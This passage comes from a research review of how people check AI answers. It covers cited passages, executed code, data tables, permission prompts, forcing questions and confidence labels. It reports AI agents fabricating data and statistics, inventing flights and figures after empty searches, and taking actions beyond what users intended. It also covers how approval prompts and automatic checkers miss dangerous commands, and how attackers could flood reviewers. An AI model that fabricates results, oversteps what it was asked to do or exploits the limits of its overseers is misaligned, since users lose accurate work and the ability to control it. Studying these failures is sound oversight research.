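For the overall score, the same calculation gives 0.36 ÷ 0.02, or 18 citations. Because the published figures are rounded, either result could be off by several citations. The average participant saw about 26 citations over the whole conversation, or between five and six per reply. At that number the sidebar was only slightly ahead, and its advantage was clear only among people who saw many more citations.

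The number of citations each person saw depended on what they asked and how long they kept asking, so people who saw many may have been more thorough to begin with. Comparing the layouts is still useful because they were assigned at random, but the sidebar may suit thorough people rather than long lists of sources. The study also tested many combinations of layout and skill, and a few would probably look significant by chance.

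The task differed from everyday use because people had to cite sources and watch a video about how to open them before starting. Someone who asks a chatbot for a ticket price isn't prompted to open sources in either way. A model scored the essays on the quality of their arguments, so an essay that rested on a false claim could still score well. He and Liu didn't plant any errors, so their results can't show whether people with the sidebar would have noticed a source that contradicted the chatbot.

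### Real sources that don't support the answer

In January 2024, Li and Aral collected Google's answers to the nine questions in their experiment. Two of the answers contained errors that readers could have found by checking the cited pages.

One question was about government policy to fight inflation. Google's answer recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation and tend to raise prices, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The other question was how often adults need vaccines. The answer said that a tetanus booster every ten years is "recommended for age 19-26", but the article it cited recommends the booster for a much wider range of ages. An older adult who trusted the answer could wrongly conclude that they no longer needed one.

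References made people trust the inflation answer more. They had a statistically significant effect on three of the nine subjects, which were inflation, AI's effect on jobs, and civilian oversight of the police. With that many subjects, one such result could be due to chance. Even so, people were more willing to believe a wrong answer, and to share it with a friend, when it came with links, including one to an article about the opposite problem.

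Nine answers, two of them wrong, are too few to show how often this happens. The true rate for Google's system at the time could have been anywhere from about 3% to 60%, and the system has changed a great deal since. In July 2025, Ouyang and Narechania examined 1,517 references and scored each source's accuracy from 1 to 4. The averages ranged from 2.27 for Qwen to 3.25 for ChatGPT. This score mainly reflects whether the source itself is reliable. The vaccine article was accurate, so it would have scored well even though Google's summary of it was wrong.

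### A link, a card or the passage itself

Li and Aral's two examples would be easy to catch with some displays and hard with others.

| Display | What the reader sees | Inflation answer | Vaccine answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare link | A number or the name of a website | Error hidden until the reader opens the page | Error hidden until the reader opens the page and finds the ages |
| Hover card | The title, the website and a short extract | Error visible in the title | Error visible only if the extract gives the ages |
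| Supporting passage | The sentences that the claim relies on | Error visible | Error visible beside the claim |

The bare link may do the most harm with the vaccine answer, because it leads to a real article on the right subject. A reader who only glances at it has good reason to feel reassured. Someone who opens it still has to search the page for one line about age.

A hover card is enough for a reader to catch the inflation mistake, because the title contains the word "deflation". But it could mislead a reader who is checking the vaccine answer. If the extract states that adults need a booster every ten years, it confirms the true part of the claim and doesn't address the false part. Having looked at the evidence, the reader is probably more confident than before.

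With the supporting passage, the reader sees "19-26" next to a sentence that gives a wider range, and can tell that they differ without knowing anything about vaccines. The passage is enough to check the claim, as the sentence naming Ulm was for Einstein's birthplace.

The effort of checking also matters. Suppose that 5% of cited claims misstate their source and that acting on one of these would waste an hour. Opening the page and finding the right sentence might take three minutes and reveal 80% of the mistakes. This would save an average of 2.4 minutes per claim, less than the check takes, so most people would be right not to bother. Reading a passage beside the claim might take 15 seconds and would save an average of 90 seconds even if it revealed only half of the mistakes. A card that takes five seconds to read and reveals one mistake in ten would save 18 seconds. On these assumptions,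 the low click rates are a sensible response to bare links, but people would have good reason to read passages shown beside the claims.

The model may still choose a misleading quotation, so the display should include the sentences before and after it, or a link that opens the page at that point. When the software can't find any passage that supports a claim, it should say so beside the claim instead of showing an ordinary link. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell these claims from ones with a source that the software couldn't quote.

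Quoted passages help users check prices, dates, dosages and age limits, where one sentence can prove the answer wrong. They help much less with claims that most studies favour a treatment or that a flight is the cheapest, because those also depend on what the AI left out.

People might also trust an answer more because it includes a quotation, without reading the quotation, as they seem to do with numbered links. Researchers could test this by showing people the wrong vaccine answer and a corrected version, each with a bare link, a hover card or the quoted passage, and comparing how many people reject each answer in each format. If the passage helps people check, it should increase rejections of the wrong answer but not of the correct one.

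## Does showing executed code help people judge a computed result?

When an AI computes a number, such as the average of a user's own spreadsheet, there is no source passage to quote, so people need to see how the AI calculated it to check it. In the most direct experiment so far, people who saw the code doubted wrong claims more and correct claims less than people who saw only the answer. Tables, images and steps in plain words suit more people than code does, but there is little evidence yet that they help people catch more errors.

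### What code and its output prove

When software runs code and shows the result, the user learns that the calculation ran and what it returned. This is useful because a model can also write code and a plausible result without running anything. The display has to make clear that the output came from running the code, because otherwise users can't tell whether it ran.

Even when an output came from running the code, the agent may have used the wrong data. *DAComp* (2025), a test of data-analysis agents, describes one that left out two of the sources it needed and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. The calculations ran, but the analysis was invalid because almost a quarter of the records were missing.

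Executed code can show that some of the data behind a result was never measured. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to pool the results of earlier studies but couldn't read one source's numbers because they were in images. It worked out substitutes from an assumed baseline, typed them into its code and reported effects with p-values and confidence intervals. Comments in the code described the "reconstruction", but someone who saw only the output would have seen precise statistics based partly on measurements nobody had made.

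The written account of an analysis can also differ from its code. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a scientific manuscript that claimed 1,000 random rounds of a statistical check. An AI reviewer read the code and found that it instead ran 68 fixed rounds, one for each brain region.

### One drop-off, two percentages

The Gemini answer about South African mobile shoppers has a subtler problem of this kind. In that example, from Law and colleagues, the reported 31.3% is a share of all these users, but it reads like a share of those who had filled a cart:

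67.3% who filled a cart − 36% who reached the checkout = 31.3% of all users

31.3% ÷ 67.3% = 46.5% of those who had filled a cart

Only people with a cart can abandon it, so a manager who wants to know how often that happens needs the second percentage.

The choice also affects the answer's main conclusion, that the biggest drop-off comes between cart and checkout. If everyone starts by viewing a page, 32.7% leave before they add anything to a cart.

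| Where users left | Share of all users | Share of users who got that far |
|---|---|---|
| Before filling a cart | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Between cart and checkout | 31.3% | 46.5% |

As a share of all users, slightly more people leave before filling a cart, so the answer would have named the wrong step. For these two steps, the answer is right only if the manager measures losses as a share of the people who reached each step, which isn't the percentage given. The figures for the last step, from checkout to purchase, could change the ranking again. The data also record sessions, so a shopper who visits three times may count as three "users". Running the code again wouldn't reveal any of these problems, because the calculation is correct.

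Law and colleagues built an alternative in which the agent analyses the data by calling ready-made functions, such as one that keeps only mobile sessions. The software stores each step and its result in a table. When the agent writes "31.3%", it attaches the table addresses of the two results and a minus sign. Hovering over the number opens a panel filled from the table, so the explanation comes from the calculation rather than the model's description of it. The agent still chooses which results to cite, and the reader still has to notice that both percentages refer to all users.

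### What happened when people rated the claims

Law and colleagues tested this display in two experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. Participants rated ten claims about an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the claims, another third also saw four pieces of Python code with their printed output, and the rest saw the linked steps for each claim. All ten claims were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

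| Average rating | Claims only | Code and output | Linked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims, first experiment | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Correct claims, second experiment | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims, second experiment | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Gap between correct and wrong claims | −0.52 | 2.37 | 4.96 |

People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. People who also saw the code rated correct claims 2.4 points higher than wrong ones, which is good evidence that code helps. But their average rating for wrong claims was almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so many of them can't have been sure that anything was wrong.

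The results for the linked steps look far better still, but the experiment can't show how much the layout itself helped, because this version also marked every error in red, in both the claim and the panel. The marks were always right, so participants could have rated every claim correctly by following the colour, without reading the steps. In the first experiment, which had no red marks, the linked steps and the code got almost the same ratings, though people felt they understood the system better with the linked steps (2.40 compared with 1.47). That experiment had no wrong claims, so it couldn't test whether the steps help people find errors. To test that, researchers would need to show people wrong claims with linked steps and no red marks.

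Spotting the four wrong claims also took different skills. Two misreported a result. For example, the output showed 1,844 times as many sessions from the United States as from Colombia, but the claim was "over 2,000 times". Anyone who found the right line of output could see the difference. The other two came from a missing filter. One was that email brought in roughly 45% of the traffic from people aged 45 to 70, but the code had counted people of all ages. The output matched the claim, so a reader had to notice the missing line of code.

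The published average combines all four. A rating near zero could mean that people caught the misreported numbers but missed the absent filters, or that half the group caught everything. More than half of the people who saw code in this experiment were beginners at programming or had never programmed.

Code may also have reassured some people too much. Those who saw it rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 1.80, although four of its ten claims were wrong. One participant explained that "the facts mostly matched the code outputs and calculations". The rating was 0.77 with the linked steps and red marks.

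Participants only rated claims and did not have to make a decision, such as whether to redesign a checkout page. The code was also already on the screen, whereas Gemini users have to click a button to see it.

### Reading code and looking at the data

Programmers miss errors in code too, especially when the code is new to them. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 35 people looked for small changes that researchers had planted in three kinds of code. They found 88.5% of the changes in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They took about 37 seconds to find each change in their own code and 109 seconds in unfamiliar code.

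Someone who opens the code behind a chatbot's answer is usually in the last position. They may do worse than these participants, who knew there was something to find. Memory also helped participants notice what had changed, but it can't help anyone find an error that was there from the start.

Analysts who can see both the code and the data tend to use both. Gu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 people at a software company check answers from OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The answers came with an explanation, code and the original data. The researchers added tables that showed the data after each main step, and participants could sort and filter them.

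Participants began with the explanation or the code in 41 of 52 checks. Once they noticed a possible problem, they turned to the data in more than half of the cases. One task asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, and the AI missed those sold under the brand "Nivea Men". Code that selects "Nivea" looks right until the reader sees "Nivea Men" in the table. In another case, the average price of gourmet food wasn't a number, and the original table showed that the AI had used the wrong column name.

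Common sense also helped. One participant noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films, and another wanted to check whether a set of percentages added up to 100.

Reading the procedure could also mislead people. One analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, found that the result matched, and accepted a wrong answer. A better check would have started from the question and the original data. Others distrusted the tables and summaries because they couldn't tell whether the AI had produced them. An accurate label, such as "calculated from your file", would help.

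All participants had every kind of evidence, so the study can't show which kind exposes the most errors. The AI was also much weaker than current models.

In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten researchers analysing images of their own tissue samples with Claude Science, an agent that ran on newer models, either Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. To check the work, participants consulted images 101 times, the agent's explanations 50 times and its code 31 times. All ten said that an explanation and code wouldn't be enough for them to trust a result they couldn't see. Seven of the ten were comfortable with coding, so this view wasn't limited to people who couldn't read the code.

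These researchers wanted to compare the result with the tissue itself. One doubted the agent's image processing, opened the original image in a familiar viewer and found that the agent had been right. Others struggled to get such a view because the agent produced only static pictures. One of them needed 24 minutes and several corrected scripts to get a working viewer.

Participants could look at the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. In one case, the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for drawing cell boundaries. When it flagged some unusually large cells, the researcher decided that they were "just big cells" and that this depended on the tissue. Hugie and colleagues didn't measure how many errors participants caught, so the preference for images isn't evidence that images work better.

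### Editing assumptions and comparing methods

Another approach is to let people inspect and change the AI's assumptions before it writes the code. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024) compared three systems in a study of 18 people who regularly analysed data in Python. The first was an ordinary chat. The second showed users the relevant columns, the AI's assumptions about each column and a plan, and let them edit all three. The third divided the analysis into small steps, each with its own assumptions, code and result.

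The researchers chose six tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. Participants knew that finding mistakes was their job. Even so, in 31 of 108 attempts they said they had finished while an error remained, and the researchers had to give them a hint.

| System | Attempts | Hints about remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 36 | 13 |
| Editable assumptions and plan | 36 | 10 |
| Small editable steps | 36 | 8 |

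The differences pointed toward a benefit but weren't statistically significant. With 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. With both editable systems, participants did feel more in control and found the answers easier to check.

In all three systems, users could read the code and open the intermediate tables, so the study shows only what the editable parts added. Sometimes the code calculated the answer in one step or overwrote its earlier results, which left no useful table to inspect. Some participants then asked the AI to add a step that displayed more of the data. A product could add such steps by default and save a table whenever the code drops rows or combines two files.

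A list of assumptions is most useful when it appears beside the data. One participant saw the value "Unknown" in the summary of a column of drama genres and immediately changed the assumption about that column. Without the summary, the assumption might have looked sensible.

Assumptions matter even when the code contains no mistake, because analysts can often defend several methods that give different answers. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, gave 48 people with some statistical training two such questions. One was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For one question, participants saw a single analysis with its code. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each. They estimated the answer before and after, and the researchers calculated how far the displayed result had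 moved them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

A weight of 1 means that someone adopted the displayed result, and 0 means that they ignored it. People gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight when they saw several analyses. If someone first guessed 0 and the display showed 10, their final estimate would be 2.8 points closer to their first guess.

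The single analysis always had the highest or lowest result of the set, so a typical analysis would mislead people less. But even with its code and a reason for each choice, participants rarely thought of other methods. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative. People spent over two minutes longer on the display with several analyses and found it more demanding. Showing nine analyses seemed to help little more than showing three.

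### Comparing versions and running tests

People often ask an AI to revise an analysis and then need to know what changed. Programmers use a diff, a view that marks added and removed lines. If a user asks to include only people aged 45 to 70, the diff should show a new age filter. It won't reveal that a filter is missing from every version, because it marks only changes.

For data analysis, comparing results may be more useful than comparing code. The comparison could show that the filter reduced 40,000 sessions to 9,000 and changed email's share of the traffic. If neither number changed, the user would have good reason to suspect the filter hadn't worked. Gu and colleagues suggested showing such differences between steps but didn't test the idea.

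*Point, Revise, Review* (2026) describes a notebook (a document that combines code with its results) in which the user points at a result, asks for a change and reviews the revision in the same place. The paper includes a walkthrough but doesn't measure how many errors people catch. Few people seem to compare versions. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), only two of 18 professionals who make data visualizations mentioned using version control with an AI, while about four asked the model to check its own work.

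Tests can check the data as well as the code. For the claim about email, a test could require that everyone in the filtered data is between 45 and 70. It would fail if the filter were missing, and the user wouldn't have to read any Python. Other tests could check that percentages add up to 100 or that each step of a sales funnel has no more people than the one before. The South African answer would pass all of these tests because its problem is in the wording.

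The agent usually writes the tests as well as the code, so if it misunderstood the request, it may build the same mistake into both. A failed test can also mislead, because the error may be in the test. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions when Claude wrote code for one project. On fifteen of them, Claude introduced errors that it later fixed. Eight of these errors were in the tests and four were in the code itself. A user who sees a failed test therefore needs to know the expected and actual results.

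Running the code again is a simpler check. In *NotebookRAG* (2026), 24 experienced analysts rated computer-generated notebooks. Most ran at least some of the code, although they only had to judge its quality. A rerun shows whether the code works and still produces the printed result, but if the code contains invented numbers, the rerun will reproduce them.

### Which errors each display exposes

The entries below follow from how each display works and don't come from an experiment.

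| Display | Missing filter | Misreported number | Invented data | Code never run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with machine output | Clear only to a careful reader of the code | Clear from the output | Clear if the code contains the numbers | Clear, because there is no output |
| Intermediate tables | Clear from the values or the row count | Clear from the final table | Clear after comparison with the original file | Clear, because there are no tables |
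| Editable assumptions | Clear if the list covers the filter | Hidden | Clear only if the agent discloses it | Hidden |
| Change view | Clear if an earlier version had the filter | Hidden, unless it compares the answer with the output | Clear if a revision added the numbers | Hidden, unless it also compares results |
| Tests | Clear if a test covers the range | Clear if a test compares the answer with the output | Clear if a test compares the data with the source | Clear if the software shows that no test ran |

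Almost any display should include the number of rows. Anyone who knew how many records to expect would then have seen that 2,765 were missing from the *DAComp* analysis. The row count also shows when a search has found nothing. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents with online data services that can return zero rows without reporting an error. In one case, an agent searched for "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service accepted only "it". When a search failed silently, agents made up a figure in 12% of cases. Showing "0 rows found" beside the figure would warn a user who knew nothing about the code.

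Software can catch some invented data by comparing the answer with what the tools returned. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined 1,275 replies from a flight-search agent. In 1,245 of them, the agent listed only rows it had received. In 25, it garbled real entries, for example by changing the code "BR62" to "BR68". The remaining five contained invented flights such as "UA123", because the table the user had asked about had never reached the model. Few people would spot one wrong digit in a table of 103 rows, but a program that compares the agent's table with the original would find it immediately.

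### What people who don't program can use

A programmer can use every display in the table. Others could read a description in words instead of code, but Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, found that this often isn't enough. Llama 3.1, an older model, produced eight analyses of a television company's sales, and ten marketing and sales professionals reviewed them. The reviewers saw explanations that the researchers had corrected by hand to match the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus.

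Participants still missed serious flaws, including some they knew enough to catch. Most didn't notice that the AI had ignored holidays when it explained sudden peaks in sales. In another task, the AI had to predict the effect of the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed this.

The researchers then divided the explanations into separate steps, and eight of nine people caught the pricing error. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine caught it. On four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were too small to show whether alternatives help, but technical alternatives may distract people from a simple mistake.

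Several participants asked for charts and concrete results. The AI had reported the quality of one sales forecast as a "mean squared error" of about 134 million, which means little to most people. Its square root, about 11,600, shows roughly how far off a typical prediction is, in the same units as sales. A chart of predicted and actual sales would let a marketing manager judge whether that error is acceptable.

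People who don't know Python can also check a result using what they know about data. One analyst in the study by Gu and colleagues had no experience with Python but worked out the steps in SQL, a language for database queries, and compared them with the AI's comments and explanation. People who work with spreadsheets know how to filter, sort and add up columns. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an Excel add-in that pauses after each step of an analysis. The user can correct the step in ordinary language, and the agent updates the later steps.

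For the claim about email traffic, such a display might read "all visitors, 45% from email", and a marketing manager could see that the age limit was missing. Software can produce that line reliably when the agent uses a fixed set of operations, such as the nine in the system that Law and colleagues built. When an analysis needs an operation outside that set, the agent has to write new code and describe it in words, and people who can't read the code can rely only on that description.

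## Do approval prompts, forced pauses and warning marks make people check?

A plain description of an agent's work helps only if someone reads it. Software can try to make people check by asking permission before the agent acts, asking the user a question before they can accept the result, or marking the parts of an answer that seem doubtful. In the largest test of permission requests so far, people approved most of the dangerous ones. The evidence on questions is mixed. Marks can help hurried readers find the claims that need checking, but they can also lead careful readers to skip the rest.

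### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Claude Code can ask users for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them, though it grants that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

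An approval rate alone doesn't show whether users checked the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful. One user reads them all and rejects exactly those 30. Another rejects 30 at random, which on average stops about one harmful request. Both approve 97% of requests, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than commands, because a plan leaves more room for disagreement, and rejecting one may just be a way to ask for changes.

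The 97% also leaves out every action that Claude Code took without asking. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. New users let Claude Code run without asking for the whole session in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Some of them probably now watch for trouble instead of approving each step.

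### A planted dangerous command

Planting a dangerous request can show whether people approve prompts out of habit or good judgment. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

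Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic attributes such lapses to habit, and the decline fits that. But testers missed about 83% even early on, so fatigue can't be the main reason. Many may not have read the prompts, or may have read them without understanding what the command would do. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who approved fastest, which would exaggerate the decline.

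The testers showed some sensitivity to danger, but far too little to rely on. If they rejected ordinary commands about as often as real users do (3%), they were four or five times as likely to reject the dangerous one.

Real users might do better than the testers, who were in a test environment and would lose nothing if a file was deleted, or worse, because the testers knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the results to justify changing its own product, which now sends most commands to an automatic checker, called auto mode, instead of to the user. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that constantly asking people to approve commands doesn't make them safe, but wanted more independent confirmation that the checker is secure.

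The checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The published counts suggest that adding a person to catch the rest would help very little.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers rejected six (5%) of the 116 commands the checker allowed and 15% of those it blocked. Commands that were hard for the software to judge were apparently hard for people too, and requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

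The checker is weaker on some real cases. In the earlier article, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" hadn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. A prompt could help most in these cases, because the user knows what they meant. Anthropic says the checker is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

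### When to ask, and what to show

Companies already limit some approval requests to actions with serious consequences. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Operator, an OpenAI browser agent, asks for confirmation before an action with real-world effects, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand control back to a person, who can change the details of an action instead of only approving or rejecting it.

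Asking for approval less often can make people safer if it saves their attention for the requests that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers have limited attention, so too many requests can reduce safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests before sending a harmful one. Claude Code's checker currently switches to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Those prompts should flag real problems more often than the old ones did, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of whether people read them more carefully.

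Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched agents more or less closely depending on the risk, the task's complexity, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Several skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it was too long or took too much effort.

A permission prompt should therefore be short but contain the right facts. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If the prompt shows only the command, the user has to spot the word that refers to the server. A better prompt might read "Delete 14 branches from the shared server. Your colleagues will lose them too." Software could fill in the number and location from the command,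 without relying on the agent's description.

Showing the agent's own justification in an approval prompt may do more harm than good. Anthropic's checker receives only the user's requests and the tool calls, so that Claude's messages can't lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included those messages and the tool results, the checker did worse. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with people, but a sentence such as "this is safe because you approved it earlier" could easily mislead a busy user too.

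Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the irony of automation, an old idea that the more capable an automated system becomes, the harder it is for a person to step in reliably. Someone who has approved an agent's database changes for a year without making any themselves may no longer know which ones are dangerous. The paper recommends measuring how well oversight works in practice, which an employer could do with planted requests like Anthropic's.

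### Preventing problems without catching more of them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied complete approaches to oversight instead of single prompts. They had 48 people supervise agents that operated live websites, using four strategies, which differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and in how closely the user had to be involved.

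The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users faced more reliably than it affected whether they could correct one they saw. The agent took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but users weren't correspondingly better at stepping in when it did take one.

Having fewer problems is still a benefit, but an error-detection rate doesn't measure it. If the agent takes ten problematic actions with one strategy and five with another, and users stop 40% of them in both cases, six get through with the first strategy and three with the second. The result makes sense because a plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding early but doesn't make a wrong click an hour later easier to notice.

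With 48 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in how well people stepped in. People can step in only when something goes wrong, so the strategies that prevented the most problems left the fewest chances to measure this.

Chen and colleagues concluded from participants' accounts that having the right controls wasn't enough. People also had to recognise, while the agent was working, when their judgment was needed. Involving people more doesn't guarantee that they will, as the testers who clicked through 50 prompts showed.

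### Questions that interrupt the user

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about a decision before they can continue. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first. Software might delay the AI's recommendation or ask users to justify their decision.

The standard reference on cognitive forcing in AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues' (2026) summary, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with ordinary AI explanations, but people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose designs by user ratings could therefore discard the most effective ones.

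In that study, people judged single recommendations. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether forcing questions also help people judge an AI's plan for a piece of writing. They gave 214 people five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, the AI wrote a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

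Participants first rated how ready the work was. Then they met one of four screens:

- The control group only had to click "Proceed".
- The assumptions group picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- The what-if group named the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- The last group answered both kinds of question.

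Afterwards, everyone rated the work again and wrote feedback, with a bonus for good feedback. The researchers compared the feedback with the planted errors, so a participant who complained about something else counted as missing the error.

People missed the fewest errors with the assumptions question and the most with the what-if question. Based on the published effect size, the gap between those two groups was roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, but neither group differed significantly from the control group in the main analysis. False rejections were also least common with the assumptions question and most common in the control group, though none of the differences was significant. The four groups reported about the same overall effort. People found answering both kinds of question more helpful than answering either one alone, although doing both brought no clear improvement.

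A second analysis, which took account of differences between people and tasks, appears to say the opposite.

| Screen | Accuracy as published | Accuracy if the model predicted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 52% | 48% |
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |

Ghosh and colleagues describe the published column as consistent with their main results, but the assumptions group is last in that column and first in the main results. The model was most likely predicting mistakes instead of correct judgments. Reversing the numbers restores the order in the main results. This mix-up would also explain why the model makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the others, even though participants did worse on them.

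Even with that correction, it is uncertain whether the assumptions question works better than a "Proceed" button with no question. The paper gives two very different p-values for that comparison in the second analysis, 0.002 and 0.33. The safest conclusion is that the assumptions question worked better than the what-if question.

The information in a question may matter more than its wording. An AI model wrote possible assumptions for each step, so the assumptions group got new information about the plan along with the interruption, while the what-if group got the same general template for every task. One of 12 people interviewed separately had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start. The assumptions question led them back to a particular step, where they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information it didn't have. A plain list of assumptions might have had the same effect without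 forcing anyone to answer.

Interview participants also went back to the source documents to answer the questions, including some who had barely looked at the documents before. Sending people back to the sources is probably the best thing a forced pause can do, because only thinking harder about a fluent draft gives them no new evidence.

People can also check an agent's work and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked work that an agent had done for them. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. If a prompt asked "Have you tested this?", many of these people would honestly answer yes. Asking "Which test would fail if this were wrong?"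 might help more, but that prompt wasn't part of the study.

### Labels that express confidence

An interface can also mark an answer as uncertain to show people where to look. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several ways of marking uncertainty with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person spent at least 30 seconds studying one screenshot of a chatbot's correct or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

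Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a high or low confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the sources, or icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". The researchers showed high and low confidence with both correct and wrong answers.

People rated the accuracy of the answer from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some statement of confidence, the averages were:

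| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| Answers with high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers with low confidence | 3.62 |

The indicator changed ratings by as much as whether the answer was actually correct, and its effect was about the same for correct and wrong answers. If the effects simply add up, indicators that were always right would have doubled the ratings gap between correct and wrong answers, from about 0.15 points to 0.3, and indicators that were always wrong would have removed it. Both effects are small, and people on average still rated the wrong answers as fairly accurate.

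The type of indicator made even less difference. No two types differed significantly in perceived accuracy once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. After people learned whether the answer was right, the type no longer affected their trust. But trust fell more at that point among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points).

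This experiment measured participants' impressions, not whether they caught errors. Participants had no decision to make and couldn't click on anything, so the labels couldn't prompt them to check. The experiment is good evidence that people don't simply obey a confidence label, but it can't show whether a label would lead someone to look up the dose.

People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some read "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

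Effects were larger in experiments where people had to accept or reject an answer, such as the one by Sun and colleagues. Warren and colleagues also cite *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which found that expressed uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI, but that the effect depended heavily on the wording. Expressing doubt about a whole answer may make people reject more wrong answers, but it doesn't tell them which part to check.

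### Marks on particular claims

Marking individual claims solves that problem. In 2023, Google added a "double-check" button to its chatbot that searched the web for material related to each statement. It marked a statement green if it found similar content, which users could click to see, and orange if it found different content or nothing relevant. It left a statement uncoloured if it couldn't assess it or didn't treat it as factual.

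These colours are easy to misread. Green meant that a sentence matched something on the web, which doesn't prove that it was true or that the chatbot had used that page. Orange covered both claims that other websites disagreed with and claims that nobody seemed to have written about, although disagreement is a much stronger reason for doubt. A reader could also assume an uncoloured sentence was safe when the software hadn't checked it.

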